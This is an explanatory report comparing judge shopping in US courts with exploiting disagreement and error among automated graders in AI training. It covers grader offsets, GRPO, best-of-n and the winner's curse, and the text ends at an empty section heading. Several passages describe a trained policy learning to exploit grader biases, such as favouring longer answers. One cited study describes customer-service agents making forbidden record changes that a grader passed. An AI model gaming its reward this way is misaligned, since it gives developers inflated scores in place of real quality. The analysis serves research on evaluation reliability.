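# Judge shopping in courts and in AI training: exploiting differences between judges

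## What is judge shopping, and what corresponds to it in AI training?

Judge shopping means acting so that a particular judge, or one of a preferred few, hears a case. It is a narrower form of forum shopping, in which a litigant files in whichever eligible court is most likely to rule in their favour. Lawyers do both because judges differ. AI developers face a similar problem because they train and select models using scores from automatic graders, which disagree with each other and make mistakes. Optimizing for high scores therefore favours some answers that the graders overrate, along with good ones. Courts have spent decades on rules against judge shopping, but whether any of those rules would help in AI training depends on how similar the two problems are.

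In a hypothetical lawsuit, a trucking company wants to block a new federal safety regulation. It can sue in the city where it has its head office or in a small town in another state where it has its largest depot. The city court assigns each new case at random to one of ten judges, and the company's lawyers estimate that four of them would block the regulation. In the small town, every new case goes to the same judge, and the lawyers estimate an 80% chance that she would block it. The regulation, the facts and the federal statutes are the same in both places, but by the lawyers' estimates, filing in the small town doubles the company's chance of winning from 40% to 80%.

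### How a federal case gets its judge

The United States has 94 federal district courts, the trial courts of the federal system. Each covers a district, which is a state or part of one, and some districts are split into smaller divisions. Venue rules determine in which districts a suit can be filed. Under the U.S. Code, someone suing the federal government may generally file where a defendant resides, where a substantial part of the events behind the claim happened, or, if the case does not concern land or buildings, where the plaintiff resides. The trucking company can file in the city, where it has its head office, and in the small town if it can show that a substantial part of the events happened at the depot. The Congressional Research Service's *Where a Suit Can Proceed* (2024) points out that challengers of government action often have more choice than ordinary plaintiffs, because a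 national rule affects people in many places at once. A nonprofit with members across the country may be able to sue wherever an affected member lives.

No national rule then decides which judge in the district gets the case. Under the U.S. Code's *Division of business among district judges*, a court with more than one judge divides the work by its own rules and orders. Macfarlane (2024) stresses in *Constitutional Case Assignment* that litigants have no right to random assignment, but most courts assign cases randomly anyway. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee describes how clerks used to shuffle 3-by-5 cards bearing the judges' names and draw the top one for each new case, a job now done by computer programs.

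Divisions create a gap in this system. Some courts draw only among the judges of the division where the plaintiff filed, and according to U.S. Courts' *Conference Acts to Promote Random Case Assignment* (2024), a litigant can pick the judge by filing in a division where only one sits. The single-judge divisions of Texas are the best-known examples. Divisions exist because states are large and people should not have to cross them to reach a courthouse. That reason matters less when the ruling will bind people who live far from the courthouse.

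A lottery stops litigants from choosing their judge, but it doesn't remove the differences between judges. In 2026 the Justice Department sued bar authorities in Washington, D.C., and the random draw gave the case to Judge Richard Leon, who had already ruled against the administration several times. Law&Crime's *DOJ lawsuit over Jeffrey Clark disbarment will be overseen by Trump critic* called this a possible boon for the defendants, who had done nothing to influence the assignment.

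Some defenders of Texas's habit of filing in small divisions argue that choosing a judge is not materially different from choosing a court, which the law tolerates. Mead, an advocate on this question, replies in *Ending Judge-Shopping in Cases Challenging Federal Law* that picking a pool of judges is categorically different from picking the judge. Numerically, that claim is too strong, since a division with one judge is just a very small pool. But when the pool shrinks to one, the assignment no longer involves any chance, and the plaintiff can read that judge's past rulings before writing the complaint.

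How much judge shopping matters depends on whom the court's order covers. An injunction is an order to do something or to stop doing it. If the small-town judge excuses only the trucking company from the regulation, the government can still enforce it against everyone else. A nationwide injunction stops the government from enforcing the regulation against anyone. If other companies have sued in other courts, the government has to win every case to keep enforcing the regulation, because a nationwide injunction from any one court is enough to block it.

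The Supreme Court narrowed this power in June 2025. In *Trump v. CASA*, it held that federal courts generally may not issue injunctions broader than needed to give the parties complete relief. It did not rule on orders that protect a nationwide class of plaintiffs, or on vacatur, by which a court strikes down an agency's regulation. The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026) counted 34 cases with nationwide injunctions in roughly the five months before the decision and 16 new ones in the year after it. The count leaves out most class actions and plain vacatur, so it understates how often one court still stops a federal rule everywhere. With so many routes still open, Sohoni (2026) finds the decision's effect hard to estimate. A plaintiff who wants to stop a federal rule nationwide still has good reason to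 care which judge gets the case.

### How a model gets its score

In machine learning, the model being trained is called the policy, a rule that turns a prompt into an answer. A grader scores the answer, and the score serves as the reward. The grader may be a program that checks a sum or runs tests on code, a reward model trained to predict which answers people prefer, or a general language model with a written rubric, which researchers call LLM-as-a-judge. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) notes that LLM judges are usually chosen because they are cheaper and faster than human grading, but warns that a grader can be perfectly consistent without agreeing with people.

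Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that answers with high rewards become more likely. In group-relative methods, several answers to the same prompt compete with each other. The best known is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 and which, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) recounts, the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt and the grader scores each of them. GRPO then converts each score into an "advantage". Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the formula in *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) is:

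advantage = (the answer's score − the group's mean score) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If four answers score 50, 60, 60 and 70, the mean is 60, the standard deviation is about 7, and the advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. The fourth answer therefore becomes more likely and the first less likely. If all four had scored 60, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the reward on that prompt, a limitation that *RePO* (2025) describes.

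Best-of-n is simpler and involves no training. The developer samples n answers from the policy, has the grader score them all, and keeps the highest-scoring one.

### Offset and noise

This report uses "adjudicator" for both judges and graders. An adjudicator's offset is a stable tendency to be more lenient or more severe than the pool's average. Noise is variation in an adjudicator's verdicts that no stable tendency explains.

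Suppose two graders each mark the same essay three times, out of 100. Grader A gives 68, 70 and 72, an average of 70. Grader B gives 52, 60 and 68, an average of 60. If that ten-point gap persists across essays, A has an offset of +5 from the pool's average of 65, and B has an offset of −5. The variation around each grader's own average is noise, which is up to two points either way for A and up to eight for B.

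A student who can choose the grader will choose A and gain ten points on average. A student who must use B but can resubmit and keep the best of three marks gets 68, which is nearly as good. Averaging B's three marks would remove most of the scatter but leave the student at 60, ten points short. Judges have offsets and noise too, but noise is much harder to measure in courts because a judge almost never decides the same case three times.

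Real graders differ by at least this much. In *ShoppingComp* (2025), a benchmark for AI shopping assistants, three graders scored the same three models. The DeepSeek grader scored every model 11 to 14 percentage points lower than the other two graders did, although all three ranked the models in the same order. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 language models each marked 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam three times, on a scale from 0 to 1000. The harshest grader averaged 219 points below the most lenient. Offsets accounted for 16.7% of the total variance in scores, compared with 7.8% for differences between one grader's repeated marks for the same essay.

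Another 14.3% came from particular graders' reactions to particular essays. A grader might be harsher than the others on one essay and more generous on the next, and repeat this pattern each time it graded them. This is closer to taste than to a fixed offset or noise, and a writer who knows a grader's taste can tailor an essay to it. The exact shares are somewhat uncertain because they come from one independent researcher's preprint, and the sampling settings produced a good part of the variation between repeated gradings.

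Offsets matter less in GRPO than one might expect. If the grader in the earlier example were ten points more lenient, the four scores would be 60, 70, 70 and 80, but the advantages would stay the same. This holds only if one grader marks the whole group. If the lenient grader marked just the first two answers, the scores would be 60, 70, 60 and 70, and the second answer, previously average, would tie for best. The offset also matters when a grader can only pass or fail an answer, because its leniency determines which answers pass.

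### Choosing, drawing again and fitting

Litigants and developers can gain from imperfect adjudicators through the same three operations.

| Operation | In court | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the adjudicator in advance | Patent owners file in a Texas division where they know which judge will hear the case | A developer picks the model that will serve as grader |
| Drawing again | A plaintiff drops most of the defendants and sues them in a new case, which gets a new random draw | Best-of-n: sample many answers and keep the one with the highest score |
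| Fitting the submission to a known adjudicator | A plaintiff cuts the number of defendants to suit the judge's views | Training makes answers longer because the grader scores long answers higher |

Choosing a judge in advance depends mostly on offsets. Judge shopping also happens outside fights over government policy, for example in patent cases. Judge Alan Albright of the Western District of Texas could for a time guarantee patent owners that he would hear their cases, and *Forum Crowding* recounts that he solicited such cases at lawyers' meetings.

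In AI training, the developer chooses the grader and may not be looking for leniency at all. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) write in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* that researchers typically pick a grader by intuition. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested 60 grader set-ups, built from ten models, on 600 answers to hard exam questions, and gave every grader the correct answer. The graders were right 96.5% of the time on average. But switching the model changed leniency, which they define as the share of a grader's errors that consist of accepting a wrong answer, by up to 56.1 percentage points. Two graders with almost the same accuracy can therefore err in opposite directions. The accuracy figure may be too high, because wherever at least 90% of the set-ups agreed, the majority verdict was taken as the truth, so a mistake that nearly all the graders shared would have counted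 as a correct verdict.

The same lawsuits provide the court examples of both drawing again and fitting. "Schedule A" cases are intellectual-property suits against long lists of online sellers, many of them in federal court in Chicago. Fackrell (2026), in *Judge Shopping & Schedule A (Guest Blog Post)*, describes plaintiffs who draw an unwelcome judge, drop all but one defendant, and refile against the rest, sometimes repeatedly until they get a judge they want. Some of these plaintiffs have said they are only adapting to each judge's view of joinder, the rules on how many defendants one suit may combine, which would make this a case of fitting the submission. Fackrell answers that, whatever they intend, the claims end up moving from sceptical judges to accommodating ones. Judging only by how the refiling works, I think she is right, because a plaintiff who only wanted to satisfy the first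 judge on joinder would have no reason to stop refiling once a friendlier one came up.

That inference could be wrong, because a plaintiff also doesn't need to split the case before a judge who is lenient about joinder. The refiled suit is better evidence. It still joins all the dropped defendants, so it does no more to address the first judge's objection than the old suit did, and the plaintiff mainly gains a new judge.

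Fitting exploits an adjudicator's preferences, and these vary among graders. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four graders and found that three were biased towards long answers and one, Skywork, was not. Padding answers would raise a policy's scores from those three but have little effect on its scores from Skywork.

The comparison in the table is imperfect because a litigant usually keeps the case and changes the judge, whereas in training and in best-of-n the grader usually stays the same and the answer changes. If all the judges in a district ruled alike, a plaintiff would gain nothing from a second draw. Best-of-n raises the score even with a single grader, because the answers vary in quality and in how badly the grader misjudges them. Part of that gain comes from better answers. Developers sample ten answers because the tenth may be better than the first,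 whereas a refiled complaint is much the same as the original. The courts' main remedy, taking the choice of judge away from the litigant, has no obvious use in a training run where nobody was choosing among graders.

The two also differ in intent. Lawyers shop for a judge deliberately, and Mead cites a Michigan decision for the point that a step taken solely to get a friendlier judge can breach a lawyer's ethical duties even when it complies with every court rule. A policy can learn to exploit a grader without intending to, or even knowing that the grader exists. If the grader adds a few points for length, longer answers will tend to score above the mean in most groups. GRPO will then make answers like them more likely, and after enough rounds the policy will write longer answers.

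## How much do judges and AI graders disagree about the same case?

Disagreement between AI graders is easy to measure because a researcher can give the same answer to five graders and compare their scores. Courts almost never have several judges decide the same case separately, so researchers have to compare judges who decided different cases. That comparison is fair only if no judge gets easier cases than the others, which a court can ensure, on average, by assigning cases by lottery.

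### What a lottery shows about judges

Suppose a clerk randomly assigns 1,000 asylum claims to two judges, 500 each. Both judges should get about the same mix of strong and weak claims, so if one grants 60% and the other 20%, the difference must come from the judges. If the claims weren't assigned at random, the first judge might simply have received stronger ones.

The United States grants asylum to people with a well-founded fear of persecution at home, for reasons such as religion or political opinion. Asylum claims are well suited to comparing judges because immigration judges, who work for the Justice Department, decide tens of thousands of them a year, and nearly all of these judges get their cases at random within their own court. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed about 140,000 of their decisions from January 2000 to August 2004.

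They did several things to make the piles comparable. They kept to 15 countries whose nationals often win asylum, compared judges within the same court, and then compared them again on applicants from a single country. For that last comparison they dropped any judge with fewer than 50 such cases. They also left out judges who sat at detention centres, because those judges did not get their cases by lot and detained applicants have more trouble finding lawyers and evidence. The gaps that remained were enormous:

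| Court and applicants | Lowest grant rate | Highest grant rate | Court average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miami, Colombians | 5% | 88% | 30% |
| New York, Albanians | 5% | 96% | 67% |
| Los Angeles, Chinese | 9% | 81% | 36% |
| San Francisco, Indians | 3% | 84% | 52% |

If the two Miami judges received similar claims, at least 83 of every 100 Colombian applicants would have got a different result from the other judge. The number could be higher, because grant rates show only how lenient each judge is overall. Two judges could each grant half their claims and still disagree about every applicant.

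The table shows extremes, so it gives little information about the typical judge. In Miami, half the judges had grant rates for Colombians more than 50% above or below the court's average, which means under 15% or over 45%. In New York, only 14% of the judges were that far from the average for Albanians, partly because the average was 67%. A judge would have to grant more than 100% of the claims to exceed that average by 50%, so the judge who granted 96% doesn't count as an outlier.

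Grant rates also varied with the judges' backgrounds. Female judges granted 53.8% of claims and male judges 37.3%. Judges who had never worked for the immigration authorities granted 48.2%, compared with 31.3% for those who had worked there for at least 11 years. These figures pool judges from different courts, where the applicants may differ, so they are weaker evidence than the comparisons within one building. However, Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found that the gender difference persisted after they adjusted for work experience and other factors.

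Other kinds of case show smaller differences. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues cite Anderson, Kling and Stith, who found a disparity of about 17%, or five months, in the sentences that federal judges imposed in 1986 and 1987. Concern about disparities of this size led to federal sentencing guidelines. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues also cite Dixon's 1972 figures on 252 officials who heard appeals from people refused disability benefits. Of the 252, 153 reversed between 36% and 55% of the refusals, 26 reversed only 21% to 30%, and 19 reversed 66% to 80%. Most officials' reversal rates were fairly close together, but an applicant who could choose one of the 19 would still have gained a lot.

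### How luck and caseloads widen the gap

More recent ranges in judges' asylum grant rates are as wide as those from 2007. *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), by TRAC, a nonprofit that publishes immigration judges' records, reports that judges' grant rates over about six years ranged from 4.8% to 97.1% in San Francisco and from 2.6% to 92.4% in New York. TRAC's newest series, which covers October 2020 to June 2026, lists one San Francisco judge who denied 2.0% of 1,187 claims and another who denied 77.9%, though of only 136 claims.

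Some of this spread is due to chance, because TRAC's reports include judges with as few as 100 decisions. If a court had 25 identical judges who each granted half of all claims in the long run, their highest and lowest grant rates after 100 decisions each would typically be about 20 percentage points apart by chance alone. After 278 decisions each, the typical number according to TRAC's 2023 reports, the gap would still be about 12 points. Comparing only the two most extreme judges in a court therefore tends to exaggerate how much they differ.

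Luck can't explain the 2007 gaps, however. The two judges in Los Angeles with the most extreme rates had decided 117 and 118 Chinese cases. A judge whose long-run rate matched the court's average of 36% would fall between about 27% and 45% in 19 out of 20 samples of that size. These two judges had rates of 9% and 81%.

Unequal caseloads are harder to rule out. In the data that Ramji-Nogales and colleagues analysed, applicants with a lawyer won 45.6% of the time and those without one 16.3%. Suppose two judges both grant asylum at these rates, but 80% of the first judge's applicants have lawyers and only 40% of the second's do. The first judge will grant about 40% of claims and the second about 28%, even though they treat similar applicants the same way. Random assignment makes such a mismatch unlikely within one court and one period, but TRAC's headline ranges don't hold nationality or legal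 representation constant.

They also don't hold the year constant, and grant rates have recently fallen sharply. According to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026), judges granted more than half of asylum claims earlier in President Biden's term and 5.5% in June 2026. Only 43% of the judges who decided asylum cases in the 2026 fiscal year had served before President Trump took office. A judge appointed in 2025 has decided cases only in years when judges granted few claims, so a six-year average makes that judge look harsh beside a colleague who retired in 2023, even if the two would have ruled alike in any given month. The older comparisons, which match judges on nationality and cover a shorter period, are better evidence of how far judges differ.

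The spread also varies by court and over time. Using figures for 2016 to 2021, TRAC's *Asylum Success Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* cited Sacramento as an example of a court where it may matter less which judge hears the case. By August 2025, Sacramento had the fourth-widest range in the country, at 84 points, according to TRAC.

### When disagreement isn't error

None of these figures shows which judge is right. An immigration judge must decide whether the applicant's story, if true, meets the legal definition of a refugee, and whether to believe it. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues expect experienced judges to differ little on the legal question and somewhat more on credibility, because assessing it is subjective. They add that a judge who grants asylum far more often than the court's average may be deciding fairly while most of the others are too severe.

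Some differences over the law are also legitimate, because two judges can read a statute differently in good faith until a higher court settles what it means. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*, the immigration scholar Stephen Legomsky responded to the 2007 findings by cautioning against drastic remedies. His caution is reasonable for modest differences. But reasonable disagreement could explain the whole gap between the two Miami judges only if more than four in five Colombian claims were close calls, which is hard to believe.

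In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 21 language models as graders and asked each to choose the better answer in 50,013 pairs. On average, two graders chose the same answer 74.0% of the time. The graders also compared the answers on 87 qualities, such as clarity, level of detail and correctness. After the researchers excluded two graders that were too strongly influenced by the order of the answers, graders that disagreed about which answer was better overall still agreed on 85.9% of these narrower comparisons.

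One pair of answers gave advice on home workouts. Of the 19 remaining graders, eight preferred one answer and 11 the other. All 19 rated the second answer as more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict rated the first as more insightful. The graders disagreed about how much each quality should count, and neither side was wrong.

Only some of the disagreement can be excused this way. When two graders chose different winners, they agreed about which answer was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time. In the other cases, one of the two graders must be mistaken if the answers do differ in accuracy.

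### Five graders score five models

Comparing pairs shows how often graders differ but not how much that matters for a model's score. For that, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, took five language models and had each of them grade the answers of all five, its own included. They used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on general topics. Each model answered every question ten times, and every grader scored every answer from 1 to 10. With one answer per question, the average scores were:

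| Model that answered | Qwen as grader | Llama as grader | GPT as grader | Gemini as grader | Claude as grader | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.02 | 8.98 | 8.20 | 9.88 | 8.68 | 8.75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.91 | 8.81 | 8.67 | 9.71 | 8.49 | 8.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.96 | 9.06 | 7.91 | 9.62 | 8.52 | 8.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.87 | 8.71 | 6.90 | 8.58 | 7.26 | 7.87 |
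| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 8.39 | 6.09 | 7.16 | 5.99 | 7.13 |

Llama gave Qwen's answers an average score of 8.39, while Claude gave them 5.99. Llama ranked Claude first, GPT ranked itself first, and the other graders ranked Gemini first. Qwen ranked itself in a tie with Gemini for first place, although the panel as a whole ranked Qwen last.

Zhu and colleagues treat each score as a sum of five parts:

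score = model's panel average + question effect + answer effect + grader's offset + residual

The panel average is the average score the five graders would give the model in the long run. The question effect is how much easier or harder this question is than usual for the model. The answer effect is how much better or worse this answer is than the model's usual answer to the same question. The offset is again measured from the panel average, but each grader now has a separate offset for each model. The residual is everything else, including one grader's own reaction to a particular answer.

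For Qwen, whose panel average is 7.13, Llama's offset is +1.26 and Claude's is −1.14. Claude's offset for GPT is only −0.23. These differences change the models' ranking. If Claude marked every model down by the same amount, its scores would be lower but its ranking would match the panel's, as happened with the DeepSeek grader in *ShoppingComp*.

### Why more questions don't help

Testing on 800 questions instead of 80 reduces the effect of chance in the questions and answers, but if Claude scores Qwen's answers 1.14 points below the panel on average, the larger test will not remove that gap.

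Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, makes the point precisely. Suppose a developer picks one grader at random from the panel and has it score one answer to each of n questions. The variance of the model's average score is then:

variance = (V_question + V_answer + V_residual) ÷ n + V_offset

Each V is the variance of one part of the score, and only the contributions of the first three shrink as the number of questions, n, grows. For Qwen, the first three variances add up to 3.28, so with 80 questions they contribute 0.04 to the total variance, while V_offset contributes 0.95. Increasing n to 800 cuts the 0.04 to 0.004 but does not change V_offset's contribution, so using ten times as many questions reduces the total variance by about 4%.

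Adding graders reduces the offset term. If two of the five graders score everything, the term falls from 0.95 to 0.36. With all five it is zero, because the study measures each offset from the panel's average, so the five offsets cancel.

### Three ways to spend the same budget

Having five graders score every answer takes five times as many grader calls as having one. Zhu and colleagues therefore compare three ways of using a fixed number of grader calls per question, B, with a panel of K graders. The formulas below leave out V_question ÷ n, which is the same for all three.

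The developer can have all K graders score each answer:

variance = (K × V_answer + V_residual) ÷ (n × B)

The offsets cancel, but five calls now cover only one answer per question instead of five, so the luck of that single attempt counts five times as much.

Alternatively, the developer can collect B answers to each question and draw one grader at random for each answer:

variance = (V_answer + V_offset + V_residual) ÷ (n × B)

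This covers more answers, and the offsets now behave like noise. Their combined effect shrinks as the number of draws grows, but they don't cancel exactly, because some graders will be drawn more often than others.

The third method, which gives the study its name, is rotation. The first answer goes to the first grader, the second to the second, and so on, starting again after the last:

variance = (V_answer + V_residual) ÷ (n × B)

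Every grader scores the same number of answers, so the offsets cancel without anyone having to score an answer twice. The variance is never higher than with the other two methods. Rotation also works with one call per question if the developer shuffles the questions before rotating the graders across them. Without the shuffle, one grader might get all the mathematics questions.

Zhu and colleagues tested how much this matters for a leaderboard by drawing 5,000 samples from their MT-Bench scores, with five calls per question. They counted how often the top model in a sample differed from the one the full panel ranked first. The variances in the table come from putting the study's estimates for Qwen into the formulas. For the single grader, V_offset is added in full.

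| How the five calls are spent | Variance of Qwen's average | Top model changed |
|---|---|---|
| One grader scores everything | 0.951 | 51.3% |
| One random grader per answer | 0.0067 | 32.8% |
| All five graders score one answer | 0.0070 | 27.2% |
| Rotation | 0.0044 | 20.0% |

Nearly all of the reduction in variance comes from using more than one grader, and rotation adds a modest further reduction. With ten times the budget, the top model still changed in about half of samples with a single grader, compared with 6.7% with random graders and 0.2% under rotation.

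The change rates somewhat overstate the problem. Many of the changes probably swapped Gemini and GPT, whose averages from the panel were only 0.03 points apart. MindEval, the study's second benchmark, uses a 1-to-5 scale to score mental-health support in simulated therapy sessions. The models were further apart on this benchmark. Qwen's average ranged from 1.69 to 3.38 depending on the grader, but using a single grader changed the top model in only 20% of samples, and the other three methods never changed it.

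A grader's offset on one task also predicts its offset on another poorly. Gemini was the most lenient grader on MT-Bench and one of the harshest on MindEval. Anyone who wants to pick a lenient grader or correct for a harsh one would have to measure the graders again for each new task.

More fundamentally, rotation cannot remove an error that all five graders share, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. They measure everything against the panel's average, and that average includes the error. Suppose every grader adds a point to answers that sound confident. The panel's average for a confident model rises by a point, each grader's offset stays the same, and rotation reproduces the inflated average. The 20.0% in the table is therefore a rate of disagreement with the panel, which may itself have ranked the wrong model first. A later section covers whether shared errors grow when a policy trains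 against such a panel.

### How often a grader contradicts itself

A grader may also give different verdicts on the same answer at different times, as the graders in Sunkavalli's essay study did. Pass-or-fail verdicts can be steadier than marks, because a small change in a grader's assessment often doesn't change whether the answer passes.

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) had a language model grade 2,160 customer-service conversations in which an AI agent could change an airline's or a shop's records. The model read each transcript twice and decided each time whether the agent had handled the request correctly. Its two verdicts matched in 98.2% of cases and differed in about 39 conversations.

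That steadiness is very weak evidence that the grader is accurate. The benchmark also has an automatic check, which compares the final records with the correct ones, and the grader agreed with it only 56.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a coin flip. Some of the disagreement may come from errors in the automatic check, since Im cites other work on the same benchmark in which agents broke the airline's rules and still left the records in the expected state.

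In 11 conversations, however, human reviewers confirmed that the agent had made a change the rules forbade, such as cancelling a booking the customer had no right to cancel. The grader passed at least ten of the 11, even when Im gave it the written rules. A stronger model passed six. When given the rules, it caught all 11 but also marked most of the conversations the agent had handled correctly as failures.

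## How much is gained by choosing or by drawing again?

Suppose a court assigns cases at random among ten judges, three of whom would rule for the plaintiff. A plaintiff who accepts the first draw wins with probability 0.3, and one who can choose the judge is certain to win. If the plaintiff can draw again instead, the probability of winning is between 0.3 and 1.

### Drawing a judge again

A plaintiff who keeps dropping the case and refiling it fails only if every draw produces one of the seven unfavourable judges. If the draws are independent, the chance of that is 0.7 for one draw, 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 for two and 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343 for three. With up to three draws, the plaintiff therefore succeeds with probability 1 − 0.343 = 0.657. In general, if each draw succeeds with probability p:

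chance of success within n draws = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Three draws add 36 percentage points to the original 30, about half of the 70 that free choice adds. The gain shrinks with each draw, from 21 points for the second to 15 for the third and about one for the tenth. If the court never returns a refiled case to a judge who has already had it, three draws succeed slightly more often, with probability 0.708.

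Refiling helps most when the judges are split. If 30% of them favour the plaintiff, three draws raise the chance of drawing a favourable judge from 30% to 66%, a gain of 36 percentage points. The gain is only about ten points if 5% of judges favour the plaintiff (from 5% to 14%) or if 90% do (from 90% to 99.9%).

Refiling also costs money, and a court may punish it. A plaintiff who has just drawn an unfavourable judge gains from another draw if:

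p × value of a favourable judge > cost of refiling + chance of a penalty × size of the penalty

Suppose a favourable judge is worth $100,000 to the plaintiff, and each refiling has a 30% chance of drawing one, costs $5,000, and carries a 10% risk of a $100,000 penalty. Refiling then has an expected gain of $30,000 and an expected cost of $15,000, so it is worthwhile. If it fails, the calculation is the same, so the plaintiff should keep refiling until a favourable judge is drawn. A constant penalty risk therefore deters either the first refiling or none of them. If the risk instead rises to 20% for the second refiling and 30% for the third, their expected costs are $25,000 and $35,000, and the plaintiff should stop after two.

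The same reasoning applies when results differ by degree. The economist Martin Weitzman studied a searcher who pays to open boxes with unknown prizes and keeps one prize. *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2019) describes this model as the most foundational in the mathematics of search. When all the boxes are alike, the searcher should stop at the first prize above a fixed threshold. The threshold is set so that the cost of opening one more box equals the average gain from opening it, where the gain is the amount by which the new prize exceeds the threshold, or zero if the prize is lower.

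Suppose marks are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and a student would give up two marks to avoid each new attempt. The threshold is then 80. A new mark has a one in five chance of beating 80, and when it does, it beats it by ten marks on average. Another attempt therefore gains a student with 80 an average of 0.2 × 10 = 2 marks, the same number the student would give up to avoid it. A student who keeps trying until a mark reaches 80 needs five attempts on average.

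*Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) applies Weitzman's rule to best-of-n, treating each sampled answer as a box and the grader's score as the prize. The method estimates the threshold while it samples, and it matched ordinary best-of-n's scores with 15–35% fewer answers on average. This saves computing time but doesn't correct the grader's mistakes, because the rule treats the score itself as the prize.

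A developer using best-of-n can go back to an earlier answer, but a plaintiff usually can't go back to a judge after dropping the case. This difference doesn't matter if the expense and risk of trying again stay the same, because a result that was too poor to accept before is still too poor. But if the risk of a penalty rises with each refiling, a plaintiff can end up stuck with a worse judge than the one they gave up.

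### The best of n scores

The gain from best-of-n depends on the average value of the highest of n scores. We assume the scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, in which about two-thirds of values lie within one standard deviation of the mean. A standard normal distribution has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

The case of two draws, a and b, is easy to do by hand. The larger of two numbers equals their average plus half the distance between them. The average of a and b is zero in the long run, so the expected maximum is half the expected distance. The difference a − b is also normal, with a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, and a normal variable with mean zero lies on average 0.80 standard deviations from zero. The expected distance is therefore 1.41 × 0.80 = 1.13, and half of that is 0.56. Larger samples need numerical calculation:

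| Number of draws | 2 | 4 | 10 | 16 | 50 | 500 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected maximum | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.54 | 1.77 | 2.25 | 3.04 | 3.85 |

The last three values come from DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov's *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions* (2014). They warn against a popular approximation, √(2 log n), which gives 2.80 instead of 2.25 for 50 draws. The maximum grows very slowly, so sampling 10,000 answers instead of ten takes a thousand times as much computation and adds only 2.3 standard deviations.

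*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* explains that the same values work for any normal distribution if you multiply them by its standard deviation and add its mean. If essay marks average 60 with a standard deviation of 8, the best of ten will average 60 + 1.54 × 8, or about 72.

### How much of the gain is real

Those 12 extra marks would all be real if the grader made no mistakes. Suppose instead that:

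score = true quality + error

Quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The variances of independent quantities add, so the score, which is quality plus error, has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of ten scores will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or about 2.18.

On average, half of that gain is a real improvement in quality. Quality and error enter the calculation in the same way, so they contribute equally to a high score on average. The selected answer is on average 1.09 better than a typical one, and the grader overrates it by another 1.09.

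Unequal variances need one more step. If the error has a variance of 3, we can think of it as the sum of three independent errors with a variance of 1 each. The score then has four equal parts, and only one of them is quality. By the same symmetry each part contributes a quarter of the gain, so a quarter is real. The general rule, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) state in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, is:

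real share of the gain = variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error)

The table applies the rule to the best of ten answers when quality has a standard deviation of 1.

| Standard deviation of error | Rise in score | Real gain | False gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 3.44 | 0.69 | 2.75 |

The worst grader in the table produces the largest rise in score and the smallest real improvement, so a developer who compared graders by how much best-of-ten raised their scores would pick the worst one.

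The false gain is an example of the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder is often whoever overestimated the prize most. Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) analysed the same effect in decisions based on estimates. If three options are equally good and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1, the option that looks best will be worse than its estimate by 0.85 on average. This shortfall shrinks as the gaps between the options widen. In Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, it is 0.54 when each option is one unit better than the next, and 0.07 when the gap is three units.

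A developer who knows the two variances can correct the winner's score by shrinking its lead over the mean. *Embedded Agency* (2019) remarks that this kind of error therefore looks like the easiest to beat, although the calculation is often infeasible in practice. If every answer's error has the same variance, the correction shrinks all the scores toward the mean by the same proportion, so the developer gets a more accurate estimate of the winner's quality but still chooses the same answer.

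Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested the rule on language models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the model proposed several rewrites, and the one that performed best on a small set of questions was selected. Hu and Tang then measured how much of the winner's lead over the other rewrites remained on separate questions. When they used 16 questions to pick the winner, only between 1% and 51% of its lead remained, depending on the model and task. Across nine settings and various numbers of questions, the rule's predictions of this share were off by an average of 6.4 percentage points. The errors in this experiment came from using too few questions, which makes it an easier test of the rule than one where the errors come from a grader's systematic tastes.

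The curse can also affect a single candidate, if the developer keeps it only when it looks like an improvement. Hu and Tang give the example of a change that makes a system worse by one standard deviation of the measurement error. The developer will usually measure a loss and reject the change. When the developer accepts it, the measurement is too high by 1.53 standard deviations on average, so a loss of 1 looks like a gain of 0.53.

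### A new judge or a new answer

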